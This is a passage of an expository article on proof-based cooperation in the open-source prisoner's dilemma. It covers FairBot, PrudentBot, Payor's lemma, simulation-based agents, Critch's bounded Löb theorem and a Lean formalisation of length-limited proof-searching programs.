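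If both tests used PA, the second would require PA to prove Con(PA) whenever the opponent was FairBot or PrudentBot, so the program would defect against FairBot and its own copy. Using PA + Con(PA) for both tests would not help, because the program would then cooperate with DefectBot if and only if PA + Con(PA) were inconsistent, and that theory cannot prove its own consistency. The second test therefore needs a stronger theory than the first. Barasz and colleagues add that a much stronger theory in the second test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

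### Why PrudentBot has to ask about a third party

Barasz and colleagues prove that any modal agent of rank 0 that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. No such agent can therefore match PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot does this by considering how its opponent would treat DefectBot, though this seems artificial because DefectBot is not in the game.

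1. Let X have the formula φ(z), and suppose that X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, so PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.
2. By D1, PA proves that this cooperation is provable. It therefore also proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
3. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. So z is provably equivalent to ⊤ in both matches, and φ(z) is equivalent to φ(⊤) in both.
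4. PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so it also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

Whether FairBot cooperates depends on what its opponent does, while CooperateBot always cooperates. An agent that checks only whether its opponent provably cooperates with it can't distinguish the two, because it finds a proof for both.

### No agent is best against everyone

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in the matches above, but it is not the best possible agent. For any feature of a program, one can write an opponent that punishes it. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against at least one modal agent, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

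Whether an agent can be exploited also depends on which opponents we allow. JustBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can exploit JustBot, but no modal agent can, because modal agents treat JustBot and FairBot alike.

Other games may have no equilibrium among modal agents. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives an example in which one player wins and the other loses. For any finite set of one player's modal agents, the other player has a modal agent that beats them all. Choosing an agent at random does not help, because there are only countably many modal agents, so some finite set has almost all the probability.

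### Payor's lemma

The proof that FairBots cooperate relies on Löb's theorem, and hence on the auxiliary sentence L. James Payor found a related result with a simpler proof:

If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

| Line | PA proves | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □x → □(□x → x) | **Necessitation** applied to the tautology x → (□x → x), then D2 |
| 2 | □x → x | Line 1 and the hypothesis |
| 3 | □(□x → x) | **Necessitation** applied to line 2 |
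| 4 | x | Line 3 and the hypothesis |

Both uses of necessitation are valid because we apply it to theorems. Line 1 applies it to a tautology, and line 3 applies it to line 2, which is a theorem because we suppose that PA *proves* □(□x → x) → x. If we assumed only that this sentence was true, line 3 would fail for the same reason as line 8 in the false proof that 2 = 1. When x is "2 = 1", the sentence is true, since PA does not prove its own consistency, but x is false.

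The proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor D3. In a reply to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a reader posted an even shorter argument using Kripke models. Suppose □(□x → x) → x is true at every world, but x is false at some world u.

1. □(□x → x) must be false at u, so u sees a world v where □x is true and x is false.
2. By the same reasoning applied to v, v sees a world where x is false.
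3. But □x is true at v, so x is true at every world v sees. This is a contradiction.

The argument goes only two steps from u and works even in models with infinite chains.

### Agents that use Payor's lemma

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, x means "everyone in the group cooperates". The implication □x → x then means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it will cooperate if it verifies that it will. According to the lemma, if it is provable that the group cooperates whenever it verifies its own trustworthiness, then the group cooperates.

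Let each program in a group cooperate if and only if PA proves □x → x, where x is the statement that every program in the group cooperates. A proof of □x → x would make them all cooperate, so PA proves □(□x → x) → x. By Payor's lemma, PA proves x, and they all cooperate.

A program cannot end up cooperating merely because it has proved that □x is false, which would also make □x → x true. A proof of ¬□x would give PA a proof of its own consistency, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

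For two players, *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* explains the idea in terms of betrayal. My opponent betrays me if there is a proof that I cooperate and the opponent defects anyway. A fair player cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will not betray it. If a and b mean that the two players cooperate, their equations are

a ↔ □(□a → b) and b ↔ □(□b → a).

Two fair players cooperate, by an argument that uses neither Löb's theorem nor D3:

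1. Suppose □a. Since a implies □b → a, it follows that □(□b → a), which is equivalent to b. So PA proves □a → b, and the second player never betrays the first.
2. This is a theorem, so by necessitation PA proves □(□a → b), which is equivalent to a.
3. The same argument with the players exchanged gives b.

The post's author found the usual argument for FairBot discouraging because it seemed to lack a mechanism, but could imagine following this argument as a player.

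The new agents nevertheless behave exactly like FairBot. If a ↔ □(□a → b), the derivability conditions are enough to show that a ↔ □b, which is FairBot's equation. By D3, a implies □a and □□a. Together with □(□a → b), this gives □b. Conversely, □b implies □(□a → b), and hence a. Payor's agents satisfy the new equation by definition, but proving that every FairBot also satisfies it requires Löb's theorem.

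This may explain some uncertainty about how much the new approach achieves. In one edit to *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, the author wondered whether the constructions were closer to Löb's theorem than they had seemed. A later edit suggests that they may be better founded, but doesn't yet explain why.

The reference page *Payor's Lemma* explains the practical hope that the lemma will extend to agents that use probabilities. Löb's theorem does not extend to them in any obvious way, because a theory that proves □x → x must also prove x, whereas we can be confident that our opinion of x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. *Comparing Payor & Löb* tries to turn Payor's lemma into a general decision procedure but does not find one that works with probabilities.

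### Is proof-based cooperation too fragile?

*Comparing Payor & Löb* calls cooperation through Löb's theorem "very fragile" because it can depend on the exact strength of the programs' theories. Someone confident that PA and PA + Con(PA) are both sound might expect the choice between them to matter little.

Barasz and colleagues describe an agent called WaitFairBot. In its simplest form, it cooperates if PA is consistent and PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Since PA is consistent, WaitFairBot acts as FairBot would given the same provable facts.

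- Against FairBot, both defect. A proof that WaitFairBot cooperates would also prove Con(PA), so FairBot finds none and defects. PA is sound, so WaitFairBot finds no proof that FairBot cooperates, and it defects too.
- Against a FairBot that uses PA + Con(PA), both cooperate. If f means that this FairBot cooperates, the two equations reduce to f ↔ □□f, and Löb's theorem gives f.

One can strengthen the consistency condition step by step. Barasz and colleagues report that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot, including PrudentBot, fails to cooperate with some version of WaitFairBot.

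Another objection is that real programs may be too opaque for proofs. Cooper and colleagues note that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, add that verifying arbitrary programs is undecidable and that trivial changes to the code can break verification. FairBot remains safe despite undecidability because it defects when there is no proof, but it may miss opportunities to cooperate. Brittleness is a problem for CliqueBot but not for modal agents, which respond to provable behaviour. Lin and colleagues propose writing strategies as readable code and having a language model interpret the opponent's program, which gives up the guarantee that a proof provides.

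Barasz and colleagues do not conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. Their model assumes that agents can exchange source code with perfect reliability and run proof searches that might take impossibly long.

### Simulation as an alternative

A program can run its opponent's code instead of proving things about it, as long as something stops the two programs from simulating each other forever. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

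When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends with probability 1. With ε = 0.1, the chain has ten runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every earlier one copies it, so both players always cooperate. A player who switched to DefectBot would get 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. That averages 1 + 3ε, which is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most ⅔.

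The approach is easy to implement and works on opponents that nobody can interpret. But it doesn't fully protect the program from exploitation, since the program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Like FairBot, the program also cooperates with CooperateBot.

Programs from the two approaches can cooperate with each other. Let e mean that the ε-grounded program is certain to cooperate with FairBot. If PA proves e, FairBot cooperates, and the ε-grounded program then cooperates whether it acts at once or copies FairBot. So PA proves □e → e, and by Löb's theorem it proves e. Oesterheld shows that the ε-grounded program also cooperates with a version of PrudentBot whose second test allows the opponent a small chance of cooperating with DefectBot. CliqueBot and any of these programs defect against each other, except that the ε-grounded program occasionally cooperates unconditionally.

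Duclaux and colleagues, who work mainly with length-limited proof-based programs, call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin", because a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. But simulation needs a random chance of stopping to end the regress, while FairBot relies on Löb's theorem.

Simulation becomes harder with three or more players. If each program simulates two others, the number of simulations can grow without limit. With ε = 0.1, the chance that the process ever stops is at most one in nine. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program use a sequence of random numbers to choose a "time step". At the first step it acts without simulating anyone. At later steps it runs all the programs with shortened sequences, which put them at earlier steps. In effect, the programs play an imaginary repeated game in which they can respond to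 what the others did in earlier rounds.

If the programs share the same random numbers, they can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold them down to. Without shared randomness, they can't always do this. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. Punishing a defector therefore takes two pirates, but without shared randomness they may not detect the defection on the same occasions. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs of a broad class can sustain full cooperation here. Programs that compare source code can sustain it, by Tennenholtz's theorem, but only if all three pirates submit exactly the expected code.

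## Do these results hold when proofs must be short?

FairBot and PrudentBot search for proofs of any length, using an imaginary halting oracle. A real program has to stop, so Critch and colleagues study programs that look only for proofs of at most k characters. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with this length limit, so it always finishes. It checks every string up to that length and cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects. CupodBot(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates.

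The limit on proof length matters even against the simplest opponents. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters. CupodBot(10⁹) finds such a proof and defects.

### What a length limit changes

Let S be the proof system the programs use, such as PA or an extension of it, and suppose S is sound. The sentence □ₖφ means that S has a proof of φ of length at most k. Only finitely many strings are that short, so a finite calculation settles whether □ₖφ is true. If it is true, S proves it, and if it is false, S proves ¬□ₖφ. Without the length limit, S still proves □φ whenever it is true, but can fail to prove ¬□φ when □φ is false.

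For any particular k and φ, S proves □ₖφ → φ for the same reason that PA proves reflection for an explicitly named proof. When proof length is unlimited, Löb's theorem implies that S proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ.

The effects of Löb's theorem return when a single proof has to cover every k. S proves □ₖ⊥ → ⊥ for each particular k, but it does not prove the single statement "for every k, □ₖ⊥ → ⊥", which is Con(S). A version of Löb's theorem for short proofs must therefore be about a formula p[k], with k as a variable, and one proof that works for all large k.

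### Critch's theorem

Several people had told Andrew Critch that they expected FairBot's behaviour to carry over to length-limited programs. Critch had seen no satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious, according to the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*. Critch (2016) supplied one, and the journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019). In its simplest form, the theorem is:

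If S ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□ₖp[k] → p[k]) for some number k₁, then there is a number k₂ such that S ⊢ ∀k > k₂ p[k].

Substituting a particular number for k in the general proof of p[k] adds only about log k symbols, so p[k] has a proof of length at most k when k is large enough. The theorem also allows other proof-length limits in the box, such as k/2, if they grow fast enough compared with log k.

Critch makes four assumptions about S:

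- S can express every computable function.
- S can write the number k in about log k symbols, as decimal and binary notation do. PA's own numerals, SS…S0, would need about k.
- Proofs may introduce abbreviations and expand them later.
- If φ has a proof of length ℓ, then S can verify that proof in another proof of length at most e(ℓ).

The last assumption adds proof lengths to the condition that provable sentences are provably provable. In the journal version, e can be any increasing computable function, but a faster-growing e requires a faster-growing length limit inside the box. Critch and colleagues later assumed that e(ℓ) is proportional to ℓ, because realistic systems can check a proof in time proportional to its length.

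The proof follows Löb's, with a limit on proof length attached to every box. It uses a second limit g(k), which grows faster than log k but much more slowly than k, for example (log k)².

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a formula L[k] for which S proves L[k] ↔ (□_g(k) L[k] → p[k]), for every k.
2. Suppose that L[k] has a proof of length at most g(k). By the fourth assumption, □_g(k) L[k] then has a proof of length at most e(g(k)). Together with the equivalence, these two proofs give a proof of p[k]. For large k, its total length is less than k.
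3. S can carry out step 2, so it proves □_g(k) L[k] → □ₖp[k] for all large k. By the hypothesis, □_g(k) L[k] then implies p[k]. This is equivalent to L[k], so S proves L[k] for all large k.
4. The proof in step 3 is a single proof of fixed length. Adapting it to a particular k adds about log k symbols, so for large k the result is no longer than g(k). S can verify this too, and so proves □_g(k) L[k] for all large k.
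5. L[k] and □_g(k) L[k] together give p[k].

### Why two DupocBots cooperate

Let p[k] be the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If p[k] has a proof of length at most k, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates. This follows from the program's code, so S proves □ₖp[k] → p[k] for every k. By Critch's theorem, S proves p[k] for all large k, with proofs short enough for the programs to find, so both copies cooperate. By the same argument, two copies of CupodBot(k) defect against each other when k is large.

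Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DupocBot would do. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% wrongly predicted that its search would find no proof and it would defect.

The two programs do not need the same limit. A program facing DupocBot(n) must prove a sentence that contains n, and if n is enormous, writing it down may exceed the program's own limit. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* reports that a small allowance for the size of the opponent's code solves this, so that any two such programs cooperate once both limits are past some threshold.

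The argument also works for programs that act at random. Critch and colleagues describe a version that looks for a short proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies playing each other both find such a proof. Each defects with probability at most 1 − q, so both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1.

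### Two doubts about the theorem

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb’s Theorem*, accepted that the theorem might be true but doubted that it applied to real programs. PA has non-standard models, which contain the ordinary numbers and "numbers" larger than all of them. No set of first-order axioms can exclude such models. Stevens argued that the threshold k₂ might therefore be a non-standard number. The theorem would then apply only to programs with infinitely large limits, and nobody could run them.

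This objection fails because "there is a number k₂" stands outside the turnstile in the theorem, including in Stevens's own statement of it, so k₂ is an ordinary number written out in the sentence that S proves. A sentence that S proves holds in every model of S, including the standard one. DupocBot checks finite strings, and whether one of them is a proof does not depend on how anyone interprets the axioms. Even if S proved only the weaker sentence "some threshold exists", its soundness would guarantee an ordinary threshold, though an ordinary number can still be far too large to use.

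The other doubt concerns a gap in the proof. In a survey of September 2026, Levine asks mathematicians to choose a specific proof system and "establish the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem", and then to use "the repaired cooperation argument" to find an explicit threshold. Levine does not explain what needs repair, but it is most likely steps 2 and 3 above. For S to carry out the argument, k must eventually exceed the length of the constructed proof, and S itself must prove that it does.

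A function f can grow without limit even though S cannot prove that it does. For example, let f(k) be k unless some number below k codes a contradiction in S, and let f stop growing at the first such number. Since S is consistent, f(k) is always k. But S cannot prove that f grows without limit, because that would amount to proving Con(S). DupocBot avoids this problem if e is a known polynomial, since elementary arithmetic shows that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k. On this reading, the gap affects the theorem's most general form, and proving an explicit bound for a particular system would close it for DupocBot.

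### A concrete proof system, checked in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues did this in November 2026. Their system S is PA with two extra constants, c_C for "cooperate" and c_D for "defect", and an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, including every formula at each step, so a proof is never shorter than the sentence it proves.

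They proved Critch's fourth assumption for this system. If a sentence has a proof of length ℓ, then S can prove, in at most P(ℓ) symbols, that such a proof exists, where P is a polynomial of degree 16. S can also prove this general fact about itself. The bound is much weaker than a linear one, but it suffices because the argument applies it only to proofs of length g(k). If g(k) is (log k)², P(g(k)) grows roughly like (log k)³², which k eventually overtakes. The journal version of Critch's theorem had already allowed for a function like P, and the new contribution was a proof that a particular system has one.

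Duclaux and colleagues verified the whole development in Lean, assuming no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. The development contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas in about 159,000 lines, of which the theorem about short proofs takes up about 96,000. They designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the code. The work took about two months.

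Lean checks every proof, so it does not matter who or what wrote the proofs. But Lean cannot check that a definition means what its author intended. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions that a reader has to examine, including those of proof length, □ₖ, and a program playing an action. They also rely on the logic library in which Saitou and Noguchi verified Solovay's theorem.

Two other Lean projects from 2026 are on related topics. A library by A. M. Berns formalises Barasz and colleagues' modal agents, whose proof searches have no length limit. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* covers nine programs with limited proof searches. People wrote the proofs for all 45 pairings, including each program against itself, and an AI system then re-proved 40 of the results without help.

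### Swapping cooperation and defection

Löb's theorem does not settle what happens when DupocBot(k) meets CupodBot(k), because no outcome is obviously self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues conjectured that, for large k, DupocBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates. They considered an argument from symmetry, since exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, but found that it did not quite work. The exchange does not change the proof checker, which might treat the two actions differently. A proof about cooperation could then be slightly shorter than the corresponding proof about defection, and only one might fit within the length limit.

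Duclaux and colleagues designed S to make the symmetry exact. Exchanging c_C and c_D throughout any proof in S gives a proof of the exchanged sentence with exactly as many symbols. This works because PA's axioms do not mention these constants, the axiom about them has the same content after the exchange, and the rules of logic treat all constants alike.

A sentence about a program also has to name it. If the name were an ordinary code number, exchanging the constants c_C and c_D would leave it unchanged, and a sentence about DupocBot would still be about DupocBot. They therefore name programs by expressions that contain both constants, built so that the exchange turns a name for DupocBot(k) into a name for CupodBot(k).

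The rest of the argument is short.

1. DupocBot(k) looks for a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates with it.
2. Exchanging the actions turns this sentence into "DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)", which is what CupodBot(k) tries to prove.
3. The two sentences have proofs of the same lengths, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot(k) would cooperate and CupodBot(k) would defect. But DupocBot(k) would then have a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates, which is impossible because S is sound.
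5. So both searches fail. DupocBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates.

This holds for every k, however small, but it depends on the design of S. If S instead coded "cooperate" as 0 and "defect" as 1, soundness would still rule out (C, D), but the symmetry would no longer be exact, and the argument would not exclude (C, C) or (D, D).

### A program that always defects

Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID(k), "defect if my cooperation implies defection", which was meant to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it finds a proof of length at most k of the sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise it cooperates. As an easy example, they gave its outcome against CooperateBot as (C, C). CooperateBot never defects, so there seems to be no such proof for DIMCID to find.

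Duclaux and colleagues prove that the answer is wrong and that DIMCID(k) defects against every opponent when k is large. Let p mean that DIMCID(k) defects and q mean that its opponent defects. Then "If I cooperate, my opponent defects" is ¬p → q, which is equivalent to "p or q".

1. By the program's definition, p ↔ □ₖ(p or q).
2. A proof of p becomes a proof of "p or q" with a few extra symbols. So if p has a proof of length at most k/2, "p or q" has one of length at most k, provided that k is large.
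3. Hence S proves □ₖ⸝₂ p → p for all large k, where the box allows proofs of length up to k/2.
4. By Critch's theorem, S proves p for all large k.

The argument does not depend on the opponent's behaviour. DIMCID fails in the same way as the agent in the five-and-ten problem. By defecting, it makes "I cooperate" false, which makes the implication true. Against CooperateBot, q is false, so p is equivalent to □ₖp, which is Henkin's sentence with a length limit.

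In a 2016 blog post, Critch had already reported this kind of behaviour in another length-limited program, IndignationBot, which defects against CooperateBot "and everyone else". The new result also settles what happens when DupocBot(k) plays DIMCID(k), which Critch and colleagues had left open. For large k, DIMCID(k) defects, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and DupocBot(k) defects too.

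### When a search fails

Löb's theorem shows that some searches succeed, and soundness shows that others fail. Neither is enough when one program acts on the failure of another's search. Three statements are easy to confuse here:

- S has no proof of φ of length at most k.
- S has a proof of ¬φ of length at most k.
- S proves ¬□ₖφ, that is, S proves that φ has no proof of length at most k.

The second and third each imply the first. The first implies the third, because S can check all the short strings one by one, but the proof in the third case may be longer than k.

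Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot(k). Let φ be the sentence "AntiBot(k) defects against its copy". AntiBot(k) looks for a proof of φ of length at most k. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

1. Suppose that φ has a proof of length at most k. AntiBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so φ is false. This is impossible, since S is sound.
2. So φ has no proof that short. The search fails and AntiBot(k) defects, which makes φ true.
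3. Suppose that whenever a search with limit k failed, S could prove the resulting action in at most k symbols. Then φ would have a proof of length at most k, which contradicts step 2.

The program's definition gives φ ↔ ¬□ₖφ, so φ is Gödel's sentence with a limit on proof length. Unlike Gödel's sentence, φ has a proof in S, but every such proof is longer than k symbols.

AntiBot shows that proving that a search has failed can take more symbols than the search's limit, but not how many more. The outcomes of some games depend on how many more it takes. CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent's code is exactly that of CupodBot(k). Against DupocBot(k) it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. DupocBot(k) will cooperate in return only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates, which requires proving that a search with limit k has failed.

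Let Con_S(n) be the sentence "no proof of length at most n ends in a contradiction". If S had a contradiction with a proof slightly shorter than k, a few more lines would turn it into a proof of any short sentence, including the one CupodTrollBot looks for, so CupodTrollBot's search would succeed. A proof that the search fails therefore also shows that S has no contradiction that short. More exactly, if DupocBot(k) finds its proof, S proves Con_S(n) in k + O((log k)²) symbols, for some n only O(log k) below k.

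S proves Con_S(n) for each particular n, since it can check every proof of that length. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák independently showed that any such proof of Con_S(n) must have at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0. This bound does not rule out a proof of about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call the question of whether one exists the bounded consistency problem, and they know of no result that settles it.

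Their Lean code covers the 78 pairings of twelve programs. It determines the outcome of 69 for all large k. Each of the other nine depends on a search like DupocBot's, which would give S a consistency proof of this kind if it succeeded. All nine involve DupocBot or its close relative CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. In each case, the opponent's cooperation depends on some search failing. If consistency proofs of about n symbols do not exist for large n, DupocBot and CIMCIC find no proof and defect, though when CIMCIC faces CupodBot, a second search must also fail. The same lower bound on proof length would make that search fail, so all nine outcomes would be known.

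PrudentBot depends on the same question. Its second test checks whether the opponent defects against DefectBot, and the original version avoids the question by running this test in the stronger theory PA + Con(PA). Critch and colleagues asked whether a length-limited version exists, and Duclaux and colleagues define one that runs both tests in S with the limit k. Against DupocBot(k), the second test requires a proof that DupocBot fails to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. S has such a proof, but it may be longer than k. This PrudentBot therefore either cooperates with both DupocBot and its own copy or defects against both, and nobody knows which.

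### How large must k be?

Some results hold for every k, while others hold only above a threshold.

| Pairing, all with limit k | Outcome | Holds for | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot and DefectBot | (D, D) | Every k | S is sound |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | (D, C) | Every k | Symmetry and soundness |
| DupocBot and CooperateBot | (C, C) | Large k | A proof exists, of unknown length |
| DupocBot and its copy | (C, C) | Large k | Critch's theorem |
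| DupocBot and DIMCID | (D, D) | Large k | Critch's theorem |
| DupocBot and CupodTrollBot | (D, C) or (C, C) | Undecided | Bounded consistency |

Duclaux and colleagues prove that the thresholds exist but do not calculate them, even for CooperateBot. For CooperateBot, they show that S has a proof by using Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that a theory proves every sentence that holds in all its models. The theorem does not show how long that proof is.

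With the degree-16 bound, k would have to be enormous to prove that two DupocBots cooperate. L[k] contains the number k, so any proof of it has at least about log₂ k symbols. Even if the polynomial were simply ℓ¹⁶, its value for a proof that short would exceed k until k reached about 2¹⁰⁸, or 3 × 10³². This is a limitation of the known proof, and the programs may well cooperate at much smaller k.

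A small threshold alone would not make DupocBot practical, because the number of strings to check grows exponentially with k. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second. The researchers conjecture that two DupocBots with a well-guided search could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate, and they ask how much the two programs' code could differ before this stopped working. They also want a length-limited version of GL that tracks how long each proof must be, so that the existing algorithm for matches between modal agents could report the necessary k as well as the outcome.

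Levine asks the underlying question about Löb's theorem, which is how many symbols the shortest proof of P can require when □P → P has a proof of k symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system would be a large step towards an explicit threshold for DupocBot. Levine suggests starting with a weak system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.
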